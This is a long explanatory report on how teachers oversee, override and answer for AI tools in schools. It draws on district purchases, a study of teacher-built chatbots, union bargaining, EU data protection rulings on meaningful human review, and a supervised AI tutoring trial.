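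In a 2025 survey cited by eSchool News, 71% of university faculty said that administrators "overwhelmingly" lead discussions about introducing AI, with little meaningful input from faculty, staff or students.

School districts have done more to guide teachers' use of AI than to set out how the district will choose it. CoSN, a professional association for school technology leaders, surveyed 607 of them between January and March for *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). Although 79% said their district had guidelines on AI, only 19% said it had updated its policy on adopting teaching materials and technology to cover AI. In a district that hasn't updated this policy, a teacher may have clear instructions on using an AI tutor responsibly but no established way to object to the district buying it.

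### Two purchases in Salinas

Teachers sometimes get an AI tool dropped by not using it. *Keeping classrooms human-centered* (2026), a brief from the California Federation of Teachers, a union, reports that the Salinas Union High School District paid $107,350 to pilot CoGrader, an AI marking tool. A curriculum specialist and the company's staff first had to enter the marking schemes and learning standards by hand. Within a year, teachers concluded that the tool's scores were less accurate than their own. Some declined to use it and kept marking as before. The district didn't renew the contract, which would have cost another $115,138.

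The same district spent over $500,000 on virtual reality headsets and a platform of science and maths lessons for them. According to CFT, managers decided this without input from teachers, and the lessons did not match the state's standards. Teachers had to rearrange the timing and order of their own lessons to use the headsets. The licences cost about $250,000 a year, though the district has only enough headsets for one classroom per school.

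The headsets show how a purchase can reduce a teacher's control over her teaching without anyone ordering her to teach differently, although they aren't an AI marking system. She still had full authority over her lesson plans, but she had to redo them because of a decision others had made.

In both cases the evidence is the union's account, and the district and the companies might describe events differently. CFT also doesn't establish that teachers' refusals ended the CoGrader contract, since the district was cutting jobs at the time and may have wanted to save money. But teachers could at least refuse to use CoGrader, because they can mark essays without it. It is harder for a teacher to opt out of a dropout score, because the district calculates it for every student whether or not she looks at it.

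### Whether a chatbot does what the teacher tells it

A teacher can try to change how an AI product behaves, which goes further than correcting one output but stops short of rejecting the product. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 27 middle school teachers from two American states. At workshops in summer 2026, the teachers watched a 20-minute introduction to a tool for building classroom chatbots, spent about an hour building and testing one, and then discussed it in focus groups.

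Each teacher set up the chatbot without programming, by describing its purpose and rules in her own words. She could also give it a character and a tone. The tool added these instructions to every question before sending it to an AI model. Teachers could choose from six models, upload course materials, and pretend to be students to see how the chatbot replied.

Most teachers cared more about how the chatbot would teach than about its personality. In the rules, 24 of the 27 teachers specified a teaching strategy, such as guiding students step by step. Fourteen set limits, such as not giving direct answers or not discussing other topics. Thirteen adapted the chatbot to their students, for instance by asking for language suitable for middle school. One planned a tutor for beginners and, for more experienced students, a coach that would ask more questions and give fewer direct answers.

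The researchers then compared the chatbots' replies with the teachers' instructions. They used an AI model to score each reply from 1 to 4, after checking its scores against their own on a fifth of the conversations. A chatbot passed if its replies were at least adequate overall:

| What the researchers checked | Chatbots that passed, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| It answered the message | 24 (89%) |
| It kept to the character and tone | 22 (81%) |
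| It followed the teacher's rules | 19 (70%) |
| It served the teacher's purpose | 16 (59%) |

Eight of the 27 chatbots therefore didn't follow their teacher's rules adequately. A reply only had to follow most of the rules to pass. A chatbot that follows four of a teacher's five rules could pass even if it breaks the one against giving answers and does students' homework for them.

The result for purpose may understate how well the chatbots did. A teacher might write that her chatbot should help students plan a whole life-science project, and a single good reply about choosing a question would serve only part of that purpose. Riahi and colleagues also suggest that a broad goal is harder to reflect in each reply than a direct rule. The results for rules and purpose differ by only three chatbots, which could easily be chance.

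The test was easy in other ways. The teachers wrote the test messages themselves, and no students took part. A student who wants an answer will probably try harder to get it than a teacher in a workshop. One teacher tested a chatbot about the water cycle by asking about something else, and it correctly refused. Another told her chatbot not to give the answer and found that "one model gave the answer and the other didn't". The models on offer included a small one from 2024, and current models probably follow instructions better. But a teacher who never tested her rule wouldn't know whether her model followed it.

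Some teachers also had trouble with the controls. One said of the personality settings that she "didn't understand what they were supposed to do", and others asked for examples and short explanations next to each box. Riahi and colleagues describe two gaps, drawing on the design researcher Donald Norman. A teacher may not find a control for what she wants, and she may not be able to tell whether the chatbot is doing it. For example, a reply can be friendly, correct and well written while doing the thinking she wanted the student to do.

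An hour is little time to learn a new tool, so practice would probably help with both gaps. But the teachers in this study had far more control than many commercial products offer. For example, even administrators couldn't turn off the mental health support in the school version of Gemini that Common Sense Media audited.

Teachers' control over the chatbot depended on decisions outside the classroom as well as on the rules they wrote. One teacher described a "very intense approval process" that new tools in her district had to pass before teachers could use them, another mentioned extra privacy checks, and some school networks blocked parts of the platform.

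### Pressure not to override

Teachers who can override an AI system may still have good reasons not to. There is little direct evidence on how often schools discourage overrides, but some ways they could do so are easy to describe.

Paperwork is probably the most ordinary obstacle to overriding AI. In the essay example, the teacher corrects five marks a week, and each correction takes three minutes. If the district also requires a written reason for every change, and each reason takes four minutes, the time spent on corrections rises from 15 minutes a week to 35, or 21 hours over the year. Approving a wrong mark takes five seconds and needs no explanation. Written reasons could reveal that the tool keeps making the same mistake, and they discourage teachers from raising marks for students they like. But if teachers have to explain themselves only when they disagree with the AI, many small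 errors won't seem worth correcting.

A teacher who can override an AI tool's choices may still have to use the tool. If her district requires every student to spend 45 minutes a week on an adaptive maths platform, she may be free to replace any exercise it picks. But she can't have a student spend that time with her instead, even if she thinks the student would learn more.

In a May 2026 poll of CFT members, 69% were somewhat or very concerned about supervisors using AI to monitor or evaluate staff. The poll covered only the union's members and didn't measure how often this happens. The U.S. Department of Education's grant priority encourages using AI to evaluate teachers. CFT gives an example of monitoring from a community college district in Los Angeles, where staff reported that Microsoft Teams reminded them to return to their desks when their laptop cameras detected no activity. Staff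 hadn't expected this from software they needed for their work. An update can change a product after a union or committee has approved it.

The Houston court doubted that a hearing officer could freely disregard a score his employer relied on. The same doubt applies to a teacher whose principal has publicly praised the new marking system, and she may be especially reluctant to overrule it in her first year. The OECD found that new and experienced teachers report similar autonomy in most countries, which is mildly reassuring, but the survey asked about things like planning lessons and choosing assessments. A new teacher can feel free to do both without feeling free to contradict a system her principal chose.

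### What unions are asking for

In a brief published on 5 August 2026, CFT asks for legal protection against this kind of pressure. The union wants workers to have enough time and resources to review an algorithm's decisions, and the right to reject, change or override them without retaliation. It also wants paid training, and a role for teachers, other staff, students and parents in approving AI for the classroom.

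These demands go further than the EU AI Act, which doesn't mention time, and they cover both individual outputs and the decision to buy a tool. They offer less to a teacher who wants a faulty tool repaired. CFT reports that 86% of its members think it is important for the union to fight for guardrails. But the question combined student privacy with human oversight, so the result doesn't show how many members would prioritize overrides.

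CFT's model is Oklahoma's Senate Bill 1734, which the state legislature passed in 2026. It bans using AI as the "primary basis" for grading, discipline, placement and other high-stakes decisions about students. It also requires an educator or another authorised employee to review AI outputs before anyone uses them in teaching, feedback, assessment or decisions. This review rule is sensible for AI that marks essays, but applied literally to an AI tutor, it would delay every hint until somebody approved it. A duty to review outputs is also different from a right to override them. Unless schools give teachers enough time and protect those who disagree with the AI, such a law could just add to the number of outputs teachers have to approve.

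California has no comparable law for education. In 2026 its legislators considered bills that would let health workers override AI without retaliation and require human oversight when employers use algorithms to discipline or dismiss people. None had become law by the time of the brief.

European unions are trying to get similar protections through collective bargaining, but most have only just started. Albrechtsen and Jensen (2026), in *AI in EDU Interim survey findings on collective bargaining*, surveyed 236 union representatives from 40 countries for the European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE). They found examples of bargaining over AI in every part of Europe the survey covered. But most of the unions' work on AI was training, sharing information and writing guidance, partly because teachers were asking their unions for help understanding AI and using it in class.

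Unions also have limited influence on government policy. A companion paper, *AI in EDU Interim survey findings on advocacy* (Albrechtsen and Jensen, 2026), reports that governments mostly consult unions instead of letting them lead, and that only a smaller group of unions actively shapes policy.

Scotland is further ahead, with national guardrails on AI in schools that protect teachers' professional judgment and set clear limits on the use of data. At a workshop in Dublin in May, the Educational Institute of Scotland explained how it had helped to negotiate them (ETUCE, 2026). A single national agreement can cover every teacher in Scotland, whereas unions in decentralised systems may have to negotiate with each local employer separately. Workshop participants named these separate negotiations as a difficulty, along with weak relations between unions and employers in some countries.

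### Iceland's pilot

Iceland involved its teachers' union from the start in a six-month AI pilot that began in autumn 2025. Teachers tried AI for planning and teaching. Anthropic (2025), which supplied one of the tools, called the project "one of the world's first comprehensive national AI education pilots".

ETUCE thought that description was misleading. Its *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education* points out that the pilot involved only about 7% of Iceland's primary and secondary teachers. About 300 teachers of younger students got Google's Gemini, and about 260 in upper secondary and vocational schools got Anthropic's Claude. They could use the tools as much or as little as they liked and didn't have to attend training. They only had to complete a short survey every few weeks. The government would evaluate the results before deciding whether schools should use such tools.

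The education directorate led the pilot. The union argued for teachers' interests while the government was designing it, helped recruit participants, and tried to keep expectations realistic. Teachers with no previous connection to the directorate or Anthropic led the upper secondary group. In ETUCE's *Preparing Teachers for the Age of AI*, the Icelandic union reports that participants became more confident and competent with AI, understood its ethical problems better, and had more say in future policy. AI has also started to come up in the union's talks with public employers about the value of teachers' work.

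This is a good way to introduce a new technology, mainly because teachers could refuse it and the government hadn't yet committed itself. It is weaker evidence that teachers were in control, because the level at which they taught determined which product they got, and the union describes its own formal role as advisory. The participants volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Greater confidence also doesn't mean that teachers are better at checking AI output, as the Greek marking experiment showed. A harder test of teachers' control will come if the evaluation is negative, or if most teachers oppose a tool that the ministry wants to keep.

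### Teachers in the lead

Some educators think that being "in the loop" is the wrong role for teachers. EdTech Hub's *From "in the loop" to "in the lead"* describes Daniela Hau's argument that teachers should lead in deciding what AI systems are for, how schools use them, and where the ethical limits are, rather than inherit and implement systems that other people have designed.

EdTech Hub, which works mainly on education in low- and middle-income countries, expects that AI will improve teaching and learning more if teachers help decide whether and how schools use it. It announced plans to test this hypothesis in what it calls sandboxes. Over six months, organisations that already work with teachers would get small grants, technical help and coaching to give teachers a bigger part in their AI projects.

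The argument is strongest for problems that a teacher can't fix by correcting outputs. If an AI marker undervalues paraphrased evidence, a few history teachers could catch this by testing it before the district buys it, which could save every teacher in the district hours of corrections. In 2023, the U.S. Department of Education similarly called for teachers to help design, choose and evaluate AI tools.

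But leading these decisions takes teachers' time. The OECD found that teachers who have opportunities to take part in school decisions tend to be more satisfied with their jobs, while those who spend more hours on school management are not consistently more satisfied. The OECD suggests that in some schools this work feels more like an administrative burden than real influence. A teacher who serves on an AI committee gives up time without gaining any power if the district ignores the committee's advice.

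Also, only a small number of teachers will take the lead in choosing tools. A district with 2,000 teachers might put ten on a committee, and the other 1,990 would still use tools others chose. They might well trust their colleagues' choice more than an administrator's, but they would still need to be able to override a wrong mark, because even a carefully chosen tool makes mistakes.

### The case for common tools

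Districts have good reasons not to let every teacher decide for herself, and the most pressing is security. In CoSN's survey, 75% of technology leaders were very concerned about AI enabling new kinds of cyberattack, and 62% about its effect on student privacy. CFT's own brief gives the example of Canvas, a platform on which schools and universities set and collect work. Hackers broke into it in May 2026 and exposed the personal information of an estimated 275 million users. A teacher who signs her class up for an unfamiliar AI tutor can't inspect how the company stores students' data.

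Another reason is that technical support is limited. In the same survey, 58% of districts said they had too few staff to support the technology used for teaching and learning. If 40 teachers each choose their own AI tools, those staff have to support dozens of products, and fewer teachers will get help when something breaks.

However, central review isn't always thorough. Only 56% of districts in the CoSN survey require vendors to provide safety information about their products. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that some district officials feel overwhelmed by the number of AI products, and that some states and districts have begun to offer guidance on vetting them. Overwhelmed officials might welcome teachers' reports that a product doesn't work.

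The security argument also applies much more to adding tools than to refusing them. A teacher who brings in an unapproved chatbot puts her students' data at risk, but marking practice essays by hand while colleagues use the approved AI marker creates no new security problem. A district can therefore keep a strict list of approved products without requiring every teacher to use them all.

Fairness to students is a better argument against individual refusals, and it also applies to overrides. Suppose an AI marker gives every essay in a year group two points too few, and the school uses the marks to choose 30 students for an advanced class. If no teacher corrects the marks, the students are still ranked correctly. If half the teachers notice and add the two points, their marks become more accurate, but the selection becomes less fair because their students move ahead of equally good students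 whose teachers didn't correct the marks.

Forbidding overrides would be a poor solution, because the marks would all be wrong, and many errors affect only some students anyway. The school needs to find out about the error and correct it for everyone before it chooses students for the class. Teachers therefore need a way to report the fault, and somebody needs the power to fix the tool or stop using it. For practice work, where students don't compete for places, differences between teachers matter much less, and schools have always accepted them.

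District technology leaders also want discretion when their state sets the rules. In CoSN's survey, 69% wanted non-binding state guidance on AI tools for teaching, and very few wanted formal requirements. One reason was the fear that states would impose requirements without funding them. A teacher could object similarly if her district required her to use an AI marking tool but gave her no time to check its marking.

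## Who is responsible when a teacher has approved a wrong decision

A teacher who approves an AI mark puts her name to it, even if she had no say over the tool that produced it. Suppose her school's essay marker gives second-language writers two points too few. She has four such students, reads their essays quickly, and approves marks that look a bit low but plausible. A year later, the district finds the bias by comparing thousands of marks, each recorded under the name of the teacher who approved it.

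The vendor built the AI marking tool, the district bought it, the head teacher decided which essays it would mark, and the teacher gave final approval. The teacher's responsibility depends on what she could have noticed and changed, but people looking for someone to blame may start with her because her name is on the record.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that people who operate automated systems can take the blame for failures over which they had limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

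One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they mistakenly shut off pumps that the plant needed. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to looking only at them and overlooking the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

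She considers a moral crumple zone more than a scapegoat, because it makes the technology seem faultless and the person seem like the faulty part. In the essay example, if the school reprimands the teacher and keeps the AI marker, next year's second-language writers will get the same low marks.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. It indicated to technicians that it hadn't delivered the dose, so they had no way of knowing about the fault unless a patient reported pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had blamed the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised event.

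The biased essay marker is more like the Therac-25, because the teacher can't see the pattern from her own class. If the district finds it through slow statistical work, people may well blame the vendor. The teacher is more likely to be blamed for a single glaring mistake. If the AI fails an excellent essay and a parent posts it online, everyone can see the error she would have noticed by reading it. Some of that blame is fair if she had time to read the essay.

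### Whether teachers become scapegoats

Colonna argues that AI makes scapegoats of teachers. She is writing about universities, and her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Institutions expect teachers to check, interpret and approve what AI produces.
2. Teachers often lack the training, resources or authority to intervene meaningfully.
3. When an AI-assisted decision harms a student, people are most likely to hold the teacher responsible, and not the system or the institution's leaders.
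4. Teachers therefore take the blame for decisions they didn't really control.

The first premise is also well supported for schools, because policymakers in the United States, the EU and England all give teachers some role in overseeing AI.

The second premise is partly true. Teachers often lack guidance and time, but they can usually change a single mark, even when they can't change the tool. The premise therefore holds better for a bias throughout the tool than for one wrong mark on an essay the teacher could have read.

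The third premise has the least evidence. Colonna supports it with general work on automation, including Green's review and Elish's article, rather than cases about teachers. In some public disputes in education, by contrast, the institution had to answer for the problem, not the teachers. In Houston, the teachers' union took the district to court over its secret scores, and the district made concessions. In 2021, Portugal's data protection regulator examined a university's plan to monitor exams with software that scored each student's likelihood of cheating. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank that reviewed decisions under EU data protection law, the regulator objected that lecturers would have no specific guidelines for interpreting the scores.

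These cases are weak evidence against Colonna, though, because regulators and people who sue usually act against institutions, and a head teacher's private reprimand of a teacher leaves no court record. Her conclusion is plausible for informal blame, but she hasn't shown that it is the most likely outcome.

### Blame, discipline and legal liability

Colonna calls the teacher a "moral and legal" crumple zone, but moral blame and legal liability often fall on different people. Workplace discipline is different again:

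| | Who decides | What they look at | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Parents, students, colleagues, the press | Who could have prevented the harm, or just who was nearest | The teacher, if people know her name |
| Workplace discipline | Her employer | Whether she followed its rules | The teacher |
| Legal liability under the AI Act and EU data protection law | Regulators and courts | Who had a legal duty and broke it | The school or the vendor |

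The AI Act's fines are for breaching duties that it places on vendors, deployers and other organisations in the supply chain. When a school assigns a teacher to oversee a system, the deployer is the school, so the Act doesn't support the common worry that the teacher will be fined. Colonna accepts that formal responsibility stays with the institution, which weakens the legal half of her phrase. The main exception is a teacher who marks exams with a private chatbot account that her school doesn't permit. She might then be the deployer, though any fine would have to be proportionate.

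Discipline is a more realistic threat. Suppose a school requires teachers to review every AI mark but gives them time to review only one in five. Every teacher then breaks the rule every week, and the school can discipline any of them when a parent complains. The rule protects the school's managers but does little for students.

### How a teacher's approval can cost a student his rights

A teacher who approves marks without examining them can harm students in a second way. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Article 29 Working Party, the body of European regulators that first interpreted the GDPR, reads this as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the student complains.

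There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Schools will find them hard to use. A recital in the GDPR, which helps to interpret the law, adds that such a decision "should not concern a child". According to *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, the regulators would allow such decisions about children only in certain circumstances, such as to protect a child's welfare. Marking exams faster is not a comparable reason.

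When a school relies on the contract or consent exception, the student can ask for a person to intervene, give his side and contest the result. He is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved in any decision that Article 22 covers. But the article covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a teacher makes the decision with the AI's help, the prohibition and these particular rights do not apply. That is reasonable if she has really considered his work, but if she only clicked "approve", he has lost these protections without anyone having considered it.

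A student keeps some rights even when a decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum found that in such cases regulators often enforced the GDPR's other rules, such as those on transparency. The AI Act's right to an explanation also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output.

### What counts as a human decision

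Regulators saw early on that organisations might add a person for appearances, so they require oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and carried out by someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". The reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives rubber-stamping automatically generated profiles as an example of involvement that doesn't count.

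The Future of Privacy Forum found that regulators and courts looked at how the whole organisation worked. They were more likely to accept that people had made a decision when staff had training, detailed guidance on what else to consider, or a duty to write their own assessment. In the Portuguese case, the university argued that its lecturers would take the final decision. This didn't satisfy the regulator, which warned that without detailed guidance lecturers might "validate the systems' decisions as a rule".

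The Spanish regulator applied a less strict standard in January 2021, when it accepted that a bank's customer profiling fell outside Article 22 because employees used their own judgment. The Future of Privacy Forum describes that reasoning as an outlier.

The main court ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency to explain, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

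The court rejected this defence. It held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If the score didn't count as a decision, nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the agency could reply that it hadn't decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

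A student could easily get the same two answers. The vendor tells him that the teacher decides, and the teacher tells him that she doesn't know why the software scored him so low. DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI* (2023) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner quickly saw a parallel between credit scoring and AI that prepares decisions for people.

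How far the judgment applies to schools is less clear. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, each responsible for its own use of the data. A school's vendor often processes students' data on the school's behalf, which makes the school responsible for both the score and the decision. The CJEU also didn't specify how much attention a person must give a score before the decision counts as that person's own.

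The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, says that reviewers should be able to consider facts that the algorithm ignores. If they can't, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. The regulator also warns that a reviewer may doubt her own judgment when an algorithm gives a precise score and she has only an impression. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final guidance, published that July, also requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

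The Dutch regulator accepts that a reviewer's freedom can have limits and that people have biases of their own. For an exam, the relevant facts might include a page the scanner missed or a correct answer the marking scheme didn't anticipate.

*Teachers in the loop* (Colonna, 2023) examines whether and how far Article 22 applies to automatic assessment in universities. Colonna draws on that work in a later article, where she treats guidelines, instructions and training for reviewers as essential. She also concludes that the review must be substantial enough to change the AI's decision where necessary.

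### A failing mark confirmed in ten seconds

Suppose an AI system marks a 16-year-old's end-of-year history exam in an EU country and gives him 46 out of 100. The pass mark is 50, and if he fails he has to repeat the year. His teacher sees the score and a button marked "confirm", and she clicks it after ten seconds.

Repeating a year is very probably a significant effect. The case would be weaker if the student could resit the exam two weeks later, because regulators consider how long a decision's consequences last.

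The harder question is whether the decision was solely automated. His teacher knows the subject well and has the authority to change the mark. But his answers run to 1,500 words, which take six minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and in ten seconds she could read about 40 words. If she spent only those ten seconds on his work, she can't have assessed the relevant data, and a regulator would have good reason to treat the decision as solely automated, which would make it unlawful unless an exception applied.

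Knowing whether the teacher opened the exam, and how much time the school gave her, would tell us more about whether she read it than her speed or her rate of agreement with the AI. If she had 200 exams to confirm in an hour, she had 18 seconds for each, and the school should have known that she couldn't read them. Confirming a mark in ten seconds doesn't alone prove that she didn't read the exam, because she may have read it the evening before and only entered her decision in the morning. Agreeing with the AI 98% of the time doesn't prove much either, because a careful teacher would also agree with a very accurate marker.

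Under the GDPR, the school would normally be responsible for the breach, because it decides why and how to use the data. To satisfy the regulator, it has to show that the teacher really made the decision, and that it gave her the time and information to do so. If it can't, it has a weak case for blaming her.

### The case for holding teachers responsible

Teachers should still sometimes answer for AI errors. A student who fails needs to talk to someone who can review his exam and correct any mistakes. Telling him that the software decided, or sending him to a vendor's helpline, doesn't help. Elish also thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice.

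Teachers are already responsible for the tools they choose. If a teacher downloads a worksheet with a wrong answer and hands it out, her students will expect her to correct it, and few people would blame the website. The same is true of a quiz she makes with a chatbot. Under policy in England, staff remain professionally responsible for documents they produce with AI. That is fair in this case, because she picked the tool and could read the quiz before using it.

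The worksheet argument depends on her control over the tool. Once the school chooses the tool, or sets a pace that rules out checking, it covers less and less:

| Situation | What the teacher controls | What she should answer for | What others should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| She makes a quiz with a chatbot she chose | The tool, the content and the timing | Mistakes in the quiz | Very little |
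| The school requires an AI marker and gives her time to read every essay | Each mark | Errors she could have seen by reading | The school and vendor, for bias across classes |
| The school requires the marker and gives her ten seconds an essay | Little more than a click | Telling the school that she can't check the marks | The school, for the marks |
| The district gives her a dropout score she can't check | How she treats the student | Using the score sensibly | The district and vendor, for the score |

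The case of the Hingham teacher who confronted two students over AI use is close to the second row, because she had looked for evidence beyond the detector's result and could defend her judgment with what she found.

In the third row, the teacher still has a duty to speak up. If she knowingly approves marks without reading them and lets parents believe otherwise, she shares some of the blame. But a new teacher who fears for her job has a much better excuse than a head of department.

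Control is also a matter of degree, and a school can exaggerate how much a teacher had by pointing out that she was free to reject any mark. In aviation, this kind of formal power can mean little. Under American rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it, although on many flights the autopilot does most of the flying. Elish points out that the autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. A vendor could similarly argue that its marking software worked correctly because it held every mark for approval.

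### What a student needs from an appeal

The student needs a person to appeal to, but that person doesn't have to be the one held responsible for the mistake. His teacher can hear his complaint first, while the school remains responsible for using AI to fail him.

But she may not be the best person to re-mark his exam, because she has already seen and approved the 46. In the Greek marking experiment, teachers who saw a wrong score corrected only about half of the error. A colleague who hasn't seen the mark would re-mark the exam more fairly. That colleague also needs the power to change the result, or the appeal will be another formality.

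Another weakness of appeals is that they help only the students who make them. Suppose the marker wrongly fails 20 students across a district. If five appeal and win, the other 15 still repeat the year. Somebody therefore has to collect and compare the successful appeals. When several involve the same fault, the district should re-mark the other students' exams without waiting for them to appeal.

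## Arrangements that could make oversight work

Few classroom teachers have time to check everything AI produces, and some errors don't show up within one class. Schools have tried versions of four arrangements: paying other people to check, limiting teachers to checks they can do well, sending the checking to specialists, and reducing the number of errors anyone has to catch.

### Tutors who approved every message

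In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi, an online maths platform used in hundreds of UK secondary schools, tested an AI tutor that couldn't send a message until a person had approved it. The seven-week trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*).

When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a hint written in advance for that mistake, and the other 74 to receive a live chat. For each chat, the platform randomly chose a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, an AI model that Google had adapted for teaching, supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM drafted each reply, and the tutor approved it, or edited or replaced it until she would have been happy to send it as her own. The 17 tutors were all qualified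 teachers and stayed on call during lessons.

LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts. The tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged and altered only one or two characters in another 2%, usually to delete an emoji. Students did well with this arrangement:

| How often students | Hint written in advance | Human tutor alone | AI with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected their mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
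| Got at least one later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The supervised AI was about as good as a human tutor at helping students correct a mistake. It may also have prepared them better for the next topic, by an estimated 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

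The trial is weaker evidence about supervision, because no students chatted with LearnLM unsupervised. The tutors may have prevented a lot of harm or made very little difference. The researchers found no harmful drafts and only five with factual errors. In one, LearnLM misquoted a student's answer about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and another contained a stray word in Chinese characters. But the researchers seem to have looked for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so their count would not include any wrong drafts that tutors approved unchanged.

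Most of the tutors' changes were to pace or tone rather than accuracy. About 44% adjusted the pace, typically because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood, and another 20% changed the tone. One tutor said she often overrode the AI because students "just got frustrated" and lost interest. An experienced teacher notices such frustration quickly, and it may matter more to a 14-year-old than a rare factual error.

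### Why a teacher with a full class can't do the same

The tutors' only job during these lessons was to tutor and supervise. They dealt with multiple-choice maths questions that had one right answer, and the platform already listed the likely misconception behind each wrong one. A classroom teacher also has to run the lesson. If 30 students each receive ten AI messages in 50 minutes, she would have to approve 300 drafts, or one every ten seconds, with no time to speak to anybody. In a history lesson, she would also have to decide whether each draft's interpretation was reasonable.

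A school could hire supervisors instead, and the cost would depend mainly on how many students chat at once. Suppose one supervisor can handle five chats. A class of 30 students who all chat throughout the lesson would need six supervisors. But if a chat opens only after a mistake, as on Eedi, and no more than five students need one at once, one supervisor is enough. A school with 40 such lessons a week would then need roughly one full-time employee. How many chats a supervisor can really handle is uncertain, because the tutors in the trial switched between supervising and tutoring too often for the researchers to measure it. In a survey after the trial, 82% of the tutors chose supporting several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature.

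The main objection to dedicated checking is that it may be hard to sustain when the AI rarely makes mistakes. If LearnLM makes one factual error in about 720 messages, a supervisor who reads 100 drafts an hour will see one about every seven hours. Her attention may drift, and a manager who sees her approve nearly everything may decide that the school doesn't need her. England's government plans to offer AI tutoring to disadvantaged pupils, and the tutors' professional body fears that the tools will lack human oversight, according to *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026).

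Removing the supervisors would be risky on present evidence. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the amount of human tutor involvement appears to be a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works. *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) describes a study in which AI tutors did worse than human teachers and one tool struggled to give good feedback. This is compatible with the Eedi result, because a qualified teacher could rewrite every message there. But Google and Eedi both have a commercial interest in AI tutoring, and a school shouldn't expect the same results from a different product that nobody checks.

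### Checking against a standard

Schools that can't afford supervisors can at least ask teachers to check what they are well placed to check. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) reports on interviews with 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, along with four administrators and a student. Most of the teachers used general chatbots, and they were willing to hand over part of a task when something outside the AI, such as a textbook or a marking scheme, defined a correct result and they could compare the AI's output with it. The researchers call this standard-anchored delegation.

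One computer science teacher asked AI for a 12-question test and found that only three or four of the questions matched the textbook. The others may have been good questions, but his students' exams would follow the textbook. He kept using AI to write tests and checked each question against the relevant chapter.

The researchers recommend different checks for different kinds of work:

| What the teacher compares the output with | Example | What the 13 teachers did | Who should check, according to the researchers |
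|---|---|---|---|
| A written standard, such as a textbook, syllabus or answer key | Quizzes and tests | Nine accepted AI drafts | The teacher who uses them |
| Her knowledge of particular students | Encouragement and emotional support | Eleven didn't use AI at all | The teacher who knows the student |
| Goals she has set for the class | Learning objectives | None accepted an AI draft | A coordinator or head of subject, for a whole term's objectives |

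A biology teacher in the study showed why knowledge of students matters. He used AI to analyse marks question by question, but he wouldn't use a forecast based on marks to grade a student who had been in hospital. The student would have failed on that forecast because the AI had no information about the illness.

Sorting work in this way can save time, because one teacher can check a quiz against the textbook for her colleagues. At two minutes a question, a 12-question quiz takes 24 minutes to check. If six teachers each checked it, they would spend nearly two and a half hours in total. They can't share the work of checking messages to parents, because each message depends on knowing a particular student.

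Farooq and colleagues also want education departments to count checking as part of teachers' workload, which unions could write into their agreements. The interviews suggest that teachers may stop checking if they aren't given time for it. One maths teacher in a government school taught classes of 50 to 70 and had lost a month of lessons to duties such as polio campaigns and elections. The teacher expected that colleagues returning to such a backlog would stop asking whether the effect of using AI was good or bad. Teachers in private schools had smaller classes and more support, including planning software and training.

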